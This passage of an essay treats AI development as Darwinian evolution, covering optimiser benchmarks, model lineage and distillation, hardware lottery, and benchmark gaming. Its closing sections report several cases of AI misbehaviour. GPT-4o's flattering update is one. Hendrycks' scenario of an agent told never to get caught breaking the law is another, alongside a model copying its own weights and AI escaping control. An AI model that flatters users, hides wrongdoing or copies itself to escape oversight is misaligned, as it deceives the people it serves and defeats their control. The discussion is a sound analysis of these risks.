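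None of the new optimisers was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for the largest models the best ones were only about 1.1 times as fast. Much of the difference from the original claims came from AdamW's settings, which many papers had copied from the recipe for GPT-3. Changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. An inventor who tuned a new optimiser but not AdamW could therefore report a doubling in speed without having improved anything.

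Still, most of the ten optimisers brought small, real gains, whereas most of the architectural changes did not. Muon and the others that treat a table of weights as a whole did best, though researchers disagree about how good these methods are. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also tuned its eleven methods extensively, and found that some did consistently worse than AdamW. According to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), it found two other optimisers, AdEMAMix and MARS, particularly strong in its larger tests. Wen and colleagues think the disagreement comes largely from batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The other benchmark's most carefully tuned experiments used small batches, which make the error signal noisier and favour methods that average it.

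Later results are more favorable to Muon. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) found that AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon over most of the training lengths it tried. That finding is about longer training, so Muon's advantage could still shrink as models grow.

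## What is inherited, and from whom

When researchers copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, they adopted choices that OpenAI had made for a much larger model. New AI systems can therefore inherit poor features along with good ones. What they inherit, and how accurately, depends on how it is passed on.

| Channel | What passes on | Accuracy | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Ideas, formulas, some settings | Limited, because readers fill the gaps | Any number |
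| Code | Exact instructions | Practically perfect | Any number |
| People who change employer | Know-how, including failures | Hard to measure | Any number |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Exact at first, then small changes | One |
| Merging | Weights | Often diluted by averaging | Two or more |
| Distillation | Behaviour | Partial | One or more |

### Papers, code and people

People who copy a method from a paper have to work out the details it leaves out, and they also adapt the method to suit their own systems, as Zhao and colleagues did with hyper-connections. Code includes those details, which may be why methods from Narang and colleagues' own code base did well in their re-test.

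Some of a laboratory's knowledge is not in its papers or code. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None had succeeded using published articles alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser of that kind.

AI researchers often move between laboratories. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI and returned in 2024. All eight researchers who wrote the Transformer paper had left Google by 2023, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. New employees know about failed experiments that papers seldom report, and they can help when a copied method doesn't work. But they forget things, and confidentiality agreements limit what they may say. It is hard to tell how accurately they pass on methods, because neither employer is likely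 to publish a comparison of the two versions.

### A recipe without the weights

A model pretrained from scratch starts with random weights. Its developers may reuse nearly all of an older model's recipe, but the new model inherits none of the older model's trained weights. OpenLLaMA, for example, has the same architecture as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it from scratch.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares models by sampling their weights at matching positions and calculating the cosine between the samples. The cosine is 1 if the samples are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

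Two models that behave alike can have very different weights. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 1,000 units has more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible orders, and the random initial weights affect which one training produces.

A model pretrained from scratch resembles an animal, which inherits genes from its parents but has to learn for itself. Some of what older models learned can still reach new ones, because new models often train on text that older models wrote. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites documented cases in which more than 98 per cent of the data for the alignment stage of training was synthetic.

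The recipe can also change because of what happened in an earlier run. When hyper-connections made training unstable, DeepSeek's engineers added a constraint, and anyone who uses the new recipe starts with it. This resembles the inheritance of acquired traits, the idea associated with Lamarck, because a problem during one model's development changed what later models inherit. But engineers have to make the change themselves. They decide which lesson to write down, and they can get it wrong, as the inventors of batch normalisation did when they explained why it worked.

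Fine-tuning is closer to Lamarck's idea, since nobody has to choose which lessons to pass on.

### Families of fine-tuned models

Laufer and colleagues studied this kind of inheritance in 1.86 million models from Hugging Face. One of their family trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members. Five of Granite's 18 children are fine-tuned models, and the rest are compressed copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have descendants. Some other families span nearly 40 generations.

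In place of DNA, Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata, the short labels that record details such as licence, task and language. They counted the terms in each model's metadata, gave rare terms more weight, and measured how much the metadata of two models overlapped. Unexpectedly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than either was to the parent.

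If traits changed only by random mutation from a single parent, siblings would be less alike than parent and child. If a licence has a 15 per cent chance of changing to a random new one each time someone fine-tunes a model, parent and child have the same licence 85 per cent of the time. Two siblings match if neither has changed, which happens about 72 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.85), and very occasionally if both have changed to the same licence. Siblings match less often because two rounds of copying separate them instead of one. For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, they must have changed in the same direction.

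The changes run strongly in one direction. The licence changed in 14.98 per cent of 320,065 inheritances and the task in 23 per cent. Laufer and colleagues looked for an order of licences in which most changes moved forwards, from one licence to another later in the order. In the best order, 84 per cent of licence changes moved forwards, and in a similar order of tasks, 95 per cent of task changes did. If changes had gone equally often both ways, no order could have had much more than half of them moving forwards. When developers replaced Google's Gemma licence, they most often chose the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, although Gemma's terms require them to pass on the original agreement. Models also tended to lose languages other than English, and their descriptions became about half as long.

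Even so, licence changes at this rate cannot produce the sibling result by themselves. If every changed licence became the same new one, siblings would still match only 72 + 2 = 74 per cent of the time. With one rate of change for all families, siblings overtake parent and child only when more than half the children make the same change. Something in the metadata must therefore change in most fine-tuned models. It could be a tag naming the parent, which siblings share and the parent lacks, or descriptions filled in by software, since about 30 per cent of derived models have text marked as automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues attribute the trends to market pressures and developers' habits, but some of the resemblance between siblings may come from default settings.

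The study also provides little evidence about how abilities are inherited, because it examines metadata rather than capabilities. A model can keep its licence and task label while becoming much worse at arithmetic. The family trees include only links that developers chose to record, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite an estimate that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face document no parent.

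### Recovering descent from the models themselves

Weights can fill some of these gaps, because fine-tuning often changes them very little. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between Llama 2 and Nous-Hermes, a model fine-tuned from it, which means the weights differ by about 2 per cent of their overall magnitude. Their program reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and compares the sample with known ancestors. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates for each of 13 models whose parents the organisations involved had documented, and found no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. But the test was small, and the program found no match for SOLAR, whose developers had increased its parent's 32 layers to 48.

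The same kind of evidence has been used in disputes. In 2025 an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Correlations between unrelated models are typically between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's.

It is harder to tell which of two related models came first than to tell that they are related. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* tests a method for recovering family trees of models without looking at their weights, using 25 small trees built for the purpose. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples. A child keeps much of its parent's gain and adds its own, so the pattern of gains shows which model descends from which. With the original training examples, the method identified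 the right parent 74 per cent of the time. With similar examples that the models had not seen, it was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 17 per cent for guessing. A separate comparison of the weights found every link between parent and child but could not determine which model was the parent.

Much cruder evidence can also indicate a model's ancestry. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared models by the single tokens they produced and assigned 59.5 per cent of 163 models to the correct family, against 18.4 per cent by chance.

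For fine-tuned models, then, researchers can test descent directly, without first having to agree on what counts as a part.

### Merging and the problem of blending

Merging makes one model from two or more by combining their weights, most simply by averaging them. The parents usually come from the same base model, so that their weights correspond. Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, treats merging as sexual reproduction, and fine-tuning or retraining from one parent as asexual reproduction.

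His basic mathematical model has one parent. Knowledge is a set of items, each with a probability of appearing in the parent's output. The child learns from *n* samples of that output and adopts their frequencies, so rare items can vanish by chance. This is the Wright-Fisher model, which biologists use for genetic drift, the random loss of variants in a finite population. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random samples differ, is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* each generation. With 200 samples, it halves in about 138 generations.

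Real data added in each generation correspond to immigrants. If *m* real examples join a much larger number of copied ones each generation, diversity settles at about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95 per cent, however large the rest of the training set is. Protecting a particular rare item takes far more real examples, about 10,000 per generation for an item that appears once in 10,000.

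Inheriting from several parents can dilute improvements, an objection that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised against Darwin in 1867. If offspring were an average of their parents, a rare improvement would be halved at each cross with an ordinary partner, leaving an eighth of it after three generations. Genes avoid this because each is passed on whole or not at all. Averaging model weights has the same problem Jenkin described, since a change found in only one of *N* parents shrinks to 1/*N* of its size in the child.

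Gilestro tested this on language models. He took a base model, Qwen2.5, and trained separate sets of extra weights, called adapters, for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On easy tasks, merged versions of a model with 0.5 billion weights answered 65 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the best specialist. With 7 billion weights, the scores were 87 and 81 per cent. On harder tasks, the merged 7-billion-weight model scored 41 per cent, no better than the best specialist. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one raised the score to 50 per cent. Merging therefore helped when the parents had different skills and diluting those skills did little harm, for instance because the base model could almost do the tasks already.

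Repeated merging was riskier in another experiment, in which three lines of models each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Lines that merged with a contemporary every generation ended at 27 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for lines that never merged. Lines that merged only when the result scored better than the unmerged parent led early, by 68 per cent to 60, but finished level with those that never merged.

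Conflicting conventions made two parent models incompatible. Gilestro trained pairs of models to interpret the same ambiguous request, such as "sort this list", in opposite ways. The merged models scored 2 to 16 per cent on these requests, although each parent scored 23 to 25 per cent under its own convention. Models that trained longer on unrelated tasks merged better, even though this should have moved their weights further apart. Across 39 pairs, the number of questions on which the parents disagreed partly predicted how badly the merge would turn out, with a rank correlation of 0.45, but the distance between their weights did not. These experiments are small, mostly with three training runs per condition, but they suggest that inheritance from several parents depends more on whether the parents' behaviours are compatible than on how closely related the parents are.

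When a model is made by averaging others, a sample of its weights is approximately the same mixture of the matching samples from its parents, so analysts can sometimes work out which models were merged and in what proportions. The maker of Monarch-7B had combined three models in proportions of 36, 34 and 30 per cent. Bin Adil and Aamir calculated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1, though they needed a list of likely parents to start from.

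### Distillation and accidental traits

In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's outputs, so analysing the student's weights will not reveal the teacher. The two models can have different architectures and come from different companies, and a student can have several teachers. X-Coder, a programming model, for example, starts from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Its developers trained it on code from several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a larger Qwen, and took the prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini.

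In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified a student model's teacher from the student's behaviour. For each candidate teacher, they measured how much more probable its outputs were under the student than under an earlier version of the student. The method found the right teacher for all 19 students they had trained themselves and for seven publicly released models, each tested against ten candidates. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to leave a recognisable trace. Telling whether a model had been distilled at all was harder, especially when the teacher was unlike those used to calibrate the test.

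Students can also pick up traits unrelated to the training material, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small teacher models to favour a particular animal and then had them write sequences of numbers. Students trained only on the numbers often came to favour the same animal. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison model, all of which had learned from unbiased teachers. The gain is the median rise, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the animal.

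| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (copies of one model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that teacher and student must start from the same weights, because they otherwise lack the internal structures that link a bias to a pattern of numbers. Tang and colleagues' results count against a strict version of this claim. They counted 5,010 successes among pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order, where chance would rarely have produced more than 586. But the effect was usually tiny, so a close relationship between teacher and student still matters a great deal.

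The copying is also inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may favour something related to its teacher's preference, such as a different colour. Distillation can therefore pass on traits that nobody selected, and can change them in the process.

### Does sharing tangle the tree?

Boudry and Friederich argue that all this sharing makes the development of AI less Darwinian. In the standard Darwinian case, inheritance is vertical, with individuals receiving their features from a few parents in the previous generation, so lines of descent form a branching tree. AI developers also borrow from contemporaries (horizontal transmission) and from older systems that aren't direct parents (oblique transmission). The branches therefore merge, and Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" as a result. They present this as a matter of degree,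 and add that companies already combine features from many products despite patents and trade secrets.

The argument works well if what evolves is a line of models. Suppose a laboratory's new model takes a share *h* of its features from the laboratory's previous model and the rest from the average of the field. If the previous model was 10 points better than average, the new one should start 10*h* points ahead, which is 9 points when *h* is 0.9 but only 3 when *h* is 0.3. The more laboratories borrow from one another, the less one model's success predicts its successor's, and the less selection among lines of models can achieve.

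But if methods are what evolves, the same borrowing is reproduction. Each time another laboratory adopts RMSNorm, RMSNorm gains a descendant. Sharing then gives selection more to act on, because a good component can spread even if the laboratory that invented it doesn't outcompete the others.

Bacteria show that the two views can both be right. They pass genes to unrelated neighbours, often on small rings of DNA called plasmids, and antibiotic resistance has spread between species this way. When geneticists compared three strains of *E. coli* in 2002, they found only 39 per cent of the combined set of proteins in all three. A single tree describes such a history badly, yet natural selection on bacteria is plainly powerful. A resistance gene that keeps its hosts alive leaves more copies, whichever species it is in. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that gene transfer is common in bacteria,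 but the bacterial example weakens their inference that a tangled tree implies weak selection.

Engineers search the literature for a remedy to a known problem, whereas a bacterium doesn't look for the gene it needs. But genes whose products must work with many others seem to transfer between species less often. Similarly, a component that depends on the rest of its network is likely to be harder to move to another network than one that works alone.

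Studies of human culture suggest that learning from several people can be essential for progress. In an experiment that Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2014, participants learned to use an image-editing program from the previous group and then taught the next. Over ten such generations, performance improved when participants could learn from five people, but not when they could learn from only one. If AI development works similarly, borrowing is part of how improvements accumulate, and forbidding it to keep lines of descent separate would slow progress.

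So tangling weakens a Darwinian description in which competing lines of models gradually diverge, but it barely weakens one in which components spread through a population of systems. Merges may soon make the first description hard to use even for fine-tuned models. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparisons of relatives, partly because merges were still rare, but they expect that merging could eventually join nearly all the families on Hugging Face into one network.

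### What secrecy changes

Leading laboratories have become less willing to share their methods. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, architecture and training method out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition as one reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. By contrast, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed reports and release their weights, and they have adopted each other's ideas within months. A secretive laboratory can read those reports too, so ideas flow into it more easily than out.

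Even when a lab keeps its methods secret, other labs can train on its models' outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to improve their own models. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September 2026, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

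After Anthropic also accused Alibaba of distillation, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, replied that the whole industry uses the technique (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is widespread and often legitimate, and says that laboratories routinely distil their own models, so the dispute is mainly about whether a company has permission to distil another company's model.

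A competitor that distils a model acquires some of its behaviour without learning the method used to make it. A model can therefore have descendants elsewhere even when its method isn't passed on. To use the method, other groups have to reinvent it or hire someone who knows it.

Ancestry is also harder to trace when a teacher model's reasoning is hidden. When Rawat and colleagues removed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from its outputs and kept only the final answers, their method no longer identified it as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, or none, so outsiders would find it hard to prove that another model descended from them.

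If laboratories stopped borrowing from one another, each would build mainly on its own earlier work, and the history of AI would look more like an ordinary family tree. Progress would be more Darwinian by Boudry and Friederich's standard, but probably slower, since a laboratory could no longer add a rival's discovery to its own. But partial separation may have an advantage. In 2016 Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd compared groups of people developing solutions in a computer task. In fully connected groups everyone copied the most successful members, and the variety of solutions fell sharply. Partly connected groups kept more variety and reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found.

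## What decides which methods survive

In Derex and Boyd's experiment, participants could see how well a solution had scored before they copied it. AI researchers rarely have such a clear measure when they choose a method to build on. Conference reviewers, laboratory managers, chip designers and paying customers all affect which methods spread, and they want different things.

### Scores, reviewers, budgets and customers

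Inventors test most methods on a benchmark first. They train one model with their change and one without it, and if the score doesn't improve, they usually drop the idea. A good benchmark makes this quick and lets strangers compare results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks also steer funding and research directions, so a popular test influences what people try next as well as what they keep.

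Peer review is a much noisier filter. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. That share would have been nearly four fifths if they had chosen papers at random. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, later found no correlation between the reviewers' quality scores for accepted papers and the number of citations those papers received.

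Conference rejection does little harm to a method that people want, because most AI researchers post their papers online before review. ICLR, a major conference, rejected the first Mamba paper in 2024. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mamba-3* that developers have since built layers of Mamba-2, the method's successor, into large hybrid models that match pure Transformers.

Citations track which methods people build on, but people also copy what is already popular. In an experiment published in 2006 by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, about 14,000 people listened to unknown songs and could download them. Some participants were in one of eight groups and saw how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The most popular song varied between groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but much of the order in between was due to luck.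 Something similar probably happens among activation functions or optimisers of nearly equal quality, though we can't rerun the history of AI to check.

Inside a laboratory, which methods survive depends largely on the computing budget. A full-sized training run costs too much to repeat for every idea, so engineers test ideas on small models and scale up the ones that do best. If a laboratory sets aside a tenth of the cost of its main run for such tests, it can afford 100 tests that each cost a thousandth of the main run, or ten that each cost a hundredth. Methods that show their benefit early, in small models and without much retuning, therefore have an advantage. Engineers can end up scaling up a method that helps less in large models, or dropping one that would have helped more. The re-test by Zhao and colleagues suggests this, since the ranking of the successful changes shifted between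 1.2 and 3 billion weights.

Customers seldom know which methods are inside the models they choose, but they notice price and speed, which depend on the architecture. Lahoti and colleagues explain that the designers of Mamba-2 aimed for fast training. By 2026, models were producing long chains of reasoning and working in parallel as agents, so the cost of running a model mattered more, and the designers of Mamba-3 made that their starting point.

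Customers can also choose a product because it merely appears useful, as Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, observes (Hendrycks, 2023, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*). In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, partly based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who tried the new version in tests liked it, but it flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

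### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had most of the ideas behind modern image recognition, including convolution and a practical way to send error signals back through a network. But their computers ran on general-purpose processors that did only a few calculations at a time. Graphics chips, developed for video games, could do thousands at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

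For more than twenty years, neural networks looked worse than they were. We know the idea was good because better hardware eventually arrived. Current losers of the lottery are harder to identify. Capsule networks, for example, group artificial neurons into small bundles that vote on what an image contains. *Learning with Capsules* (2022) attributes much of their slowness to software tuned for a narrow set of common operations. That may be right, but nobody knows whether capsule networks would outperform their rivals if they ran as fast.

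Recent architectures show the pressure to suit the hardware. Today's AI chips do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, units that can only multiply blocks of numbers. To keep them busy, a program has to do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. *ReplaySSM* (2026) calculates the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic for Mamba-2 when it generates text. For each number in its state, a layer does about five operations and, at 16-bit precision, reads two bytes and writes two, which makes 1.25 operations per byte. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 300 per byte to keep its tensor cores fully busy, so the layer could use less than half a per cent of their capacity. Serving many users together doesn't help, because each conversation has its own state.

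In response, Mamba-3 turned the state update into a matrix multiplication. The new layer does up to four times as much arithmetic per token in about the same time, because the chip would otherwise have been idle while data arrived from memory. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, this change raised average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Hardware had also shaped Mamba-2, whose single shrinking factor allowed training on tensor cores but made it less expressive than the first Mamba.

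Researchers have also had to adapt sparse attention to the hardware. A model that attends to only a few earlier tokens needs less computation in theory, but fetching those tokens is slow if they are scattered through memory. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) found that many such methods bring no matching gain in speed, and its own design selects whole blocks of adjacent tokens. *FSA* (2025) reports that the existing code for this design still left much of the theoretical saving unrealised on a wide range of models, and presents a rewritten version.

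The laboratory MiniMax gave hardware as one of its reasons for going back from linear to full attention. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, the head of pretraining for its M2 model writes that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it definitively beats full attention. Many linear designs are limited by memory access, even in training, so without heavy optimisation MiniMax would have left much of its computing power unused. LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running language models, concluded that an efficient attention method needs mature infrastructure, data and evaluation as well as a good algorithm. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported MiniMax's next attempt at efficient attention.

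Chip makers also adapt their products to the methods that win. Nvidia's Blackwell chips sped up matrix multiplication much more than they sped up exponentials, which softmax needs, so softmax took up a larger share of the time spent on attention. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) reports that Blackwell Ultra then doubled the speed of the units that compute exponentials, and that Nvidia says the next generation, Rubin, is two to four times as fast as Blackwell at them, depending on precision. A rival method that doesn't use softmax gains nothing from these changes. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) warns that such a feedback loop can make an architecture's dominance look theoretically inevitable when it is partly a matter of convenience. Biologists call a similar loop niche construction, as when a beaver builds a dam and the pond then favours animals that live as beavers do.

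There are two good objections to calling this a lottery. The first is that regular arithmetic may be more efficient on any chip. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that a network with irregular connections needs extra wiring to bring each weight to the right circuit, so even a chip built for such networks could not fit in as much computation. The second is that fitness in biology simply means suiting the environment, so a thick coat in the Arctic doesn't count as luck. Neural networks were lucky that gamers wanted fast graphics, but a designer who shapes a new layer for a chip she knows well is not relying on luck.

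The architectures of 2025 and 2026 support a weaker form of Hooker's claim. Large models do use recurrence and sparse attention, but researchers had to put both into forms that run well on tensor cores. An idea that can't be put in such a form may never get a fair test. Two Google DeepMind researchers make this point in Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, where they write that nobody uses a different kind of hardware because nobody supports it, and nobody supports it because nobody uses it. They also give the opposite case, that matrix multiplication won on merit because it scaled best and that one standard platform allows a fair comparison of ideas. The evidence can't settle which view is right, because that would require testing ideas that people haven't built.

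### Choosing by the wrong measure

Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Machine learning has a long record of this. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used an automatic tuner to compare several language models fairly. An ordinary long short-term memory network, a design from 1997, reached an error score of 58.3 on a standard collection of newspaper text, beating the published scores of 65.4 and 62.4 for two much newer designs. A Google team led by Mario Lucic then compared seven versions of a popular kind of image generator. With enough tuning, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original.

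The gap between claimed and re-tested gains was perhaps widest in metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two images are. Papers in that field had claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. In 2020 Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim tested old and new methods under equal conditions and found only marginal gains. The same problem occurred later with AdamW, whose rivals looked better than they were because its settings had not been tuned.

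None of this requires dishonesty. Suppose a method's measured score varies randomly around its true score with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single run will on average give the true score. If someone runs the method ten times and reports the best result, that result will on average be 15 points too high, and with 27 runs it will be about 20 points too high. An inventor who tries many settings for a new method and only one for the old method inflates the new method's score in the same way, on top of any real benefit from the tuning.

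Singh and colleagues found that something like this had happened on Chatbot Arena, the most influential ranking of language models at the time. Visitors to its website type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. The entry it publicised came second, but Meta had tuned it for conversation. The downloadable version, ranked later, came around thirtieth.

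Large companies also received more data from the site. By the study's estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the votes and questions, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30 per cent. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, though the model may not have improved at anything else.

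Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and the site's organisers disputed parts of the analysis. A company that privately tests 27 versions may also find one that really is better, although the published score will still tend to exaggerate the improvement.

A benchmark can mislead even when no one is optimizing for it, because it leaves something out. MiniMax's earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of 2024. The company's engineers saw only at larger scale that it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning, a weakness the tests couldn't detect. Such gaps may affect which methods survive more than manipulated rankings do, because laboratories know that rankings are unreliable and run their own tests, whereas a gap that all the tests share can mislead everyone.

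### Would better scores be enough?

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, computer scientists who worked on artificial evolution, thought that even an accurate score could lead a search astray. They argued in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that the steps towards a distant goal often don't resemble the goal, so a search that keeps only what looks closer to it will discard them.

They had tested this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for the walls and the direction of the exit, and a program bred the networks over many generations. In the ordinary version, robots that finished closer to the exit left more offspring. The harder of their two mazes had dead ends near the exit, so robots that drove into them scored well, while those on the long way round scored badly. This version found the exit in 3 of 40 attempts, compared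 with 4 when the program picked parents at random.

In the other version, called novelty search, the program ignored the exit. A robot left more offspring if it finished far from where other robots, past and present, had finished. Once robots had already finished in the dead ends, reaching somewhere new required better steering. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 attempts.

This result depends on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places by driving off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 attempts, compared with 2 for the ordinary version. The space of possible AI methods is more like the open maze, since there are countless new ways to build a network that doesn't work, and novelty alone would be a poor guide there.

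History supports the argument better. Engineers made graphics chips faster for games, and a committee looking for the best route to machine intelligence in 1995 would probably not have funded them. Vaswani and colleagues developed the transformer to improve translation. Neural networks did worse than other methods on many standard tests for years, but they survived because a few researchers kept working on them.

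Yet AI has advanced very quickly while researchers chased benchmarks. In the annual ImageNet contest for image recognition, the best error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to about 2 per cent in 2017. The contest also produced methods that people used elsewhere. For example, the Transformer's residual connections come from the 2015 winner. Stanley and Lehman can accept much of this, because they object to ambitious goals but allow that aiming works when the goal is a step or two away. A benchmark usually sets a nearby goal, and researchers replace it when models master it.

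The lack of a single score for judging methods probably protects the field. An idea that fails on translation may do well on images, and one that reviewers dislike may appeal to a company that wants lower running costs. If every laboratory optimised the same number on the same chips, Stanley and Lehman's warning would apply much more strongly.

### Darwinian spaces and domestication

Populations can meet Lewontin's conditions to varying degrees. In a 2009 book, Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore placed them in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are the ways a population can be more or less typical of Darwin's theory. These include how accurately individuals copy their features, how smoothly fitness changes as features change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on chance. Most living species sit near the corner that holds the typical cases. Empires are a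 marginal case, because they grow at different rates but have no clear births. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves without mutating.

AI methods would only partly resemble typical cases of evolution. Code can be copied almost perfectly, but fitness is less smooth, because moving a component to another network often destroys its advantage. Some methods spread because of their own features, such as running fast or scoring well, while others spread by accident, because a famous laboratory happened to use them first. Their lines of descent are also tangled, which moves them further from the typical cases.

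Boudry and Friederich think another dimension matters most, which is how much intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct it both when they produce variants and when they choose among them, and Boudry and Friederich consider the choice more consequential. For example, a breeder who relies on random mutations still decides what kind of animal results by choosing which animals to breed.

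They therefore compare AI to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes.

Darwin also distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a planned result, from unconscious selection, in which people keep their best animals and the breed changes without anyone planning it. Much of AI looks like unconscious selection. Each laboratory picked whatever did best in its own tests, and almost the whole field came to use attention without anyone deciding that it should.

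A published method survives only if people choose to use it, because it can't copy itself. A trained model that can operate a computer, however, could in principle copy its own weights. This possibility underlies a dispute about where selection among AI systems might lead.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. If one business agent is told never to break the law and an otherwise identical one is told never to get caught breaking it, the second has every option the first has and more. It will therefore tend to earn more, and companies will copy it. This can happen even if no developer wants it, because less careful companies may outcompete careful ones that build well-behaved systems.

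Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. AI development meets Lewontin's broad definition, but only blind selection reliably produces selfishness. Dog breeding also meets that definition and has produced many meek, obedient animals because breeders wanted them. Competition can even improve safety. Airlines compete for passengers who fear crashes, and flying has become much safer.

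They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. The airline example is also limited, because a passenger shares the risk of a crash, whereas the owner of an agent that quietly breaks the law may profit while others bear the harm. Customers can't be relied on to prevent harms of this kind, which Hendrycks compares to pollution, so regulators have to do the selecting.

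In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discussed the question in the journal PNAS. They separated "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems reproduce in an open environment and selection arises by itself. They mainly warn about ecosystem scenarios, but they also doubt that breeder scenarios are stable. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers selected animals for traits such as meat or wool, which did not help them escape, while developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape.

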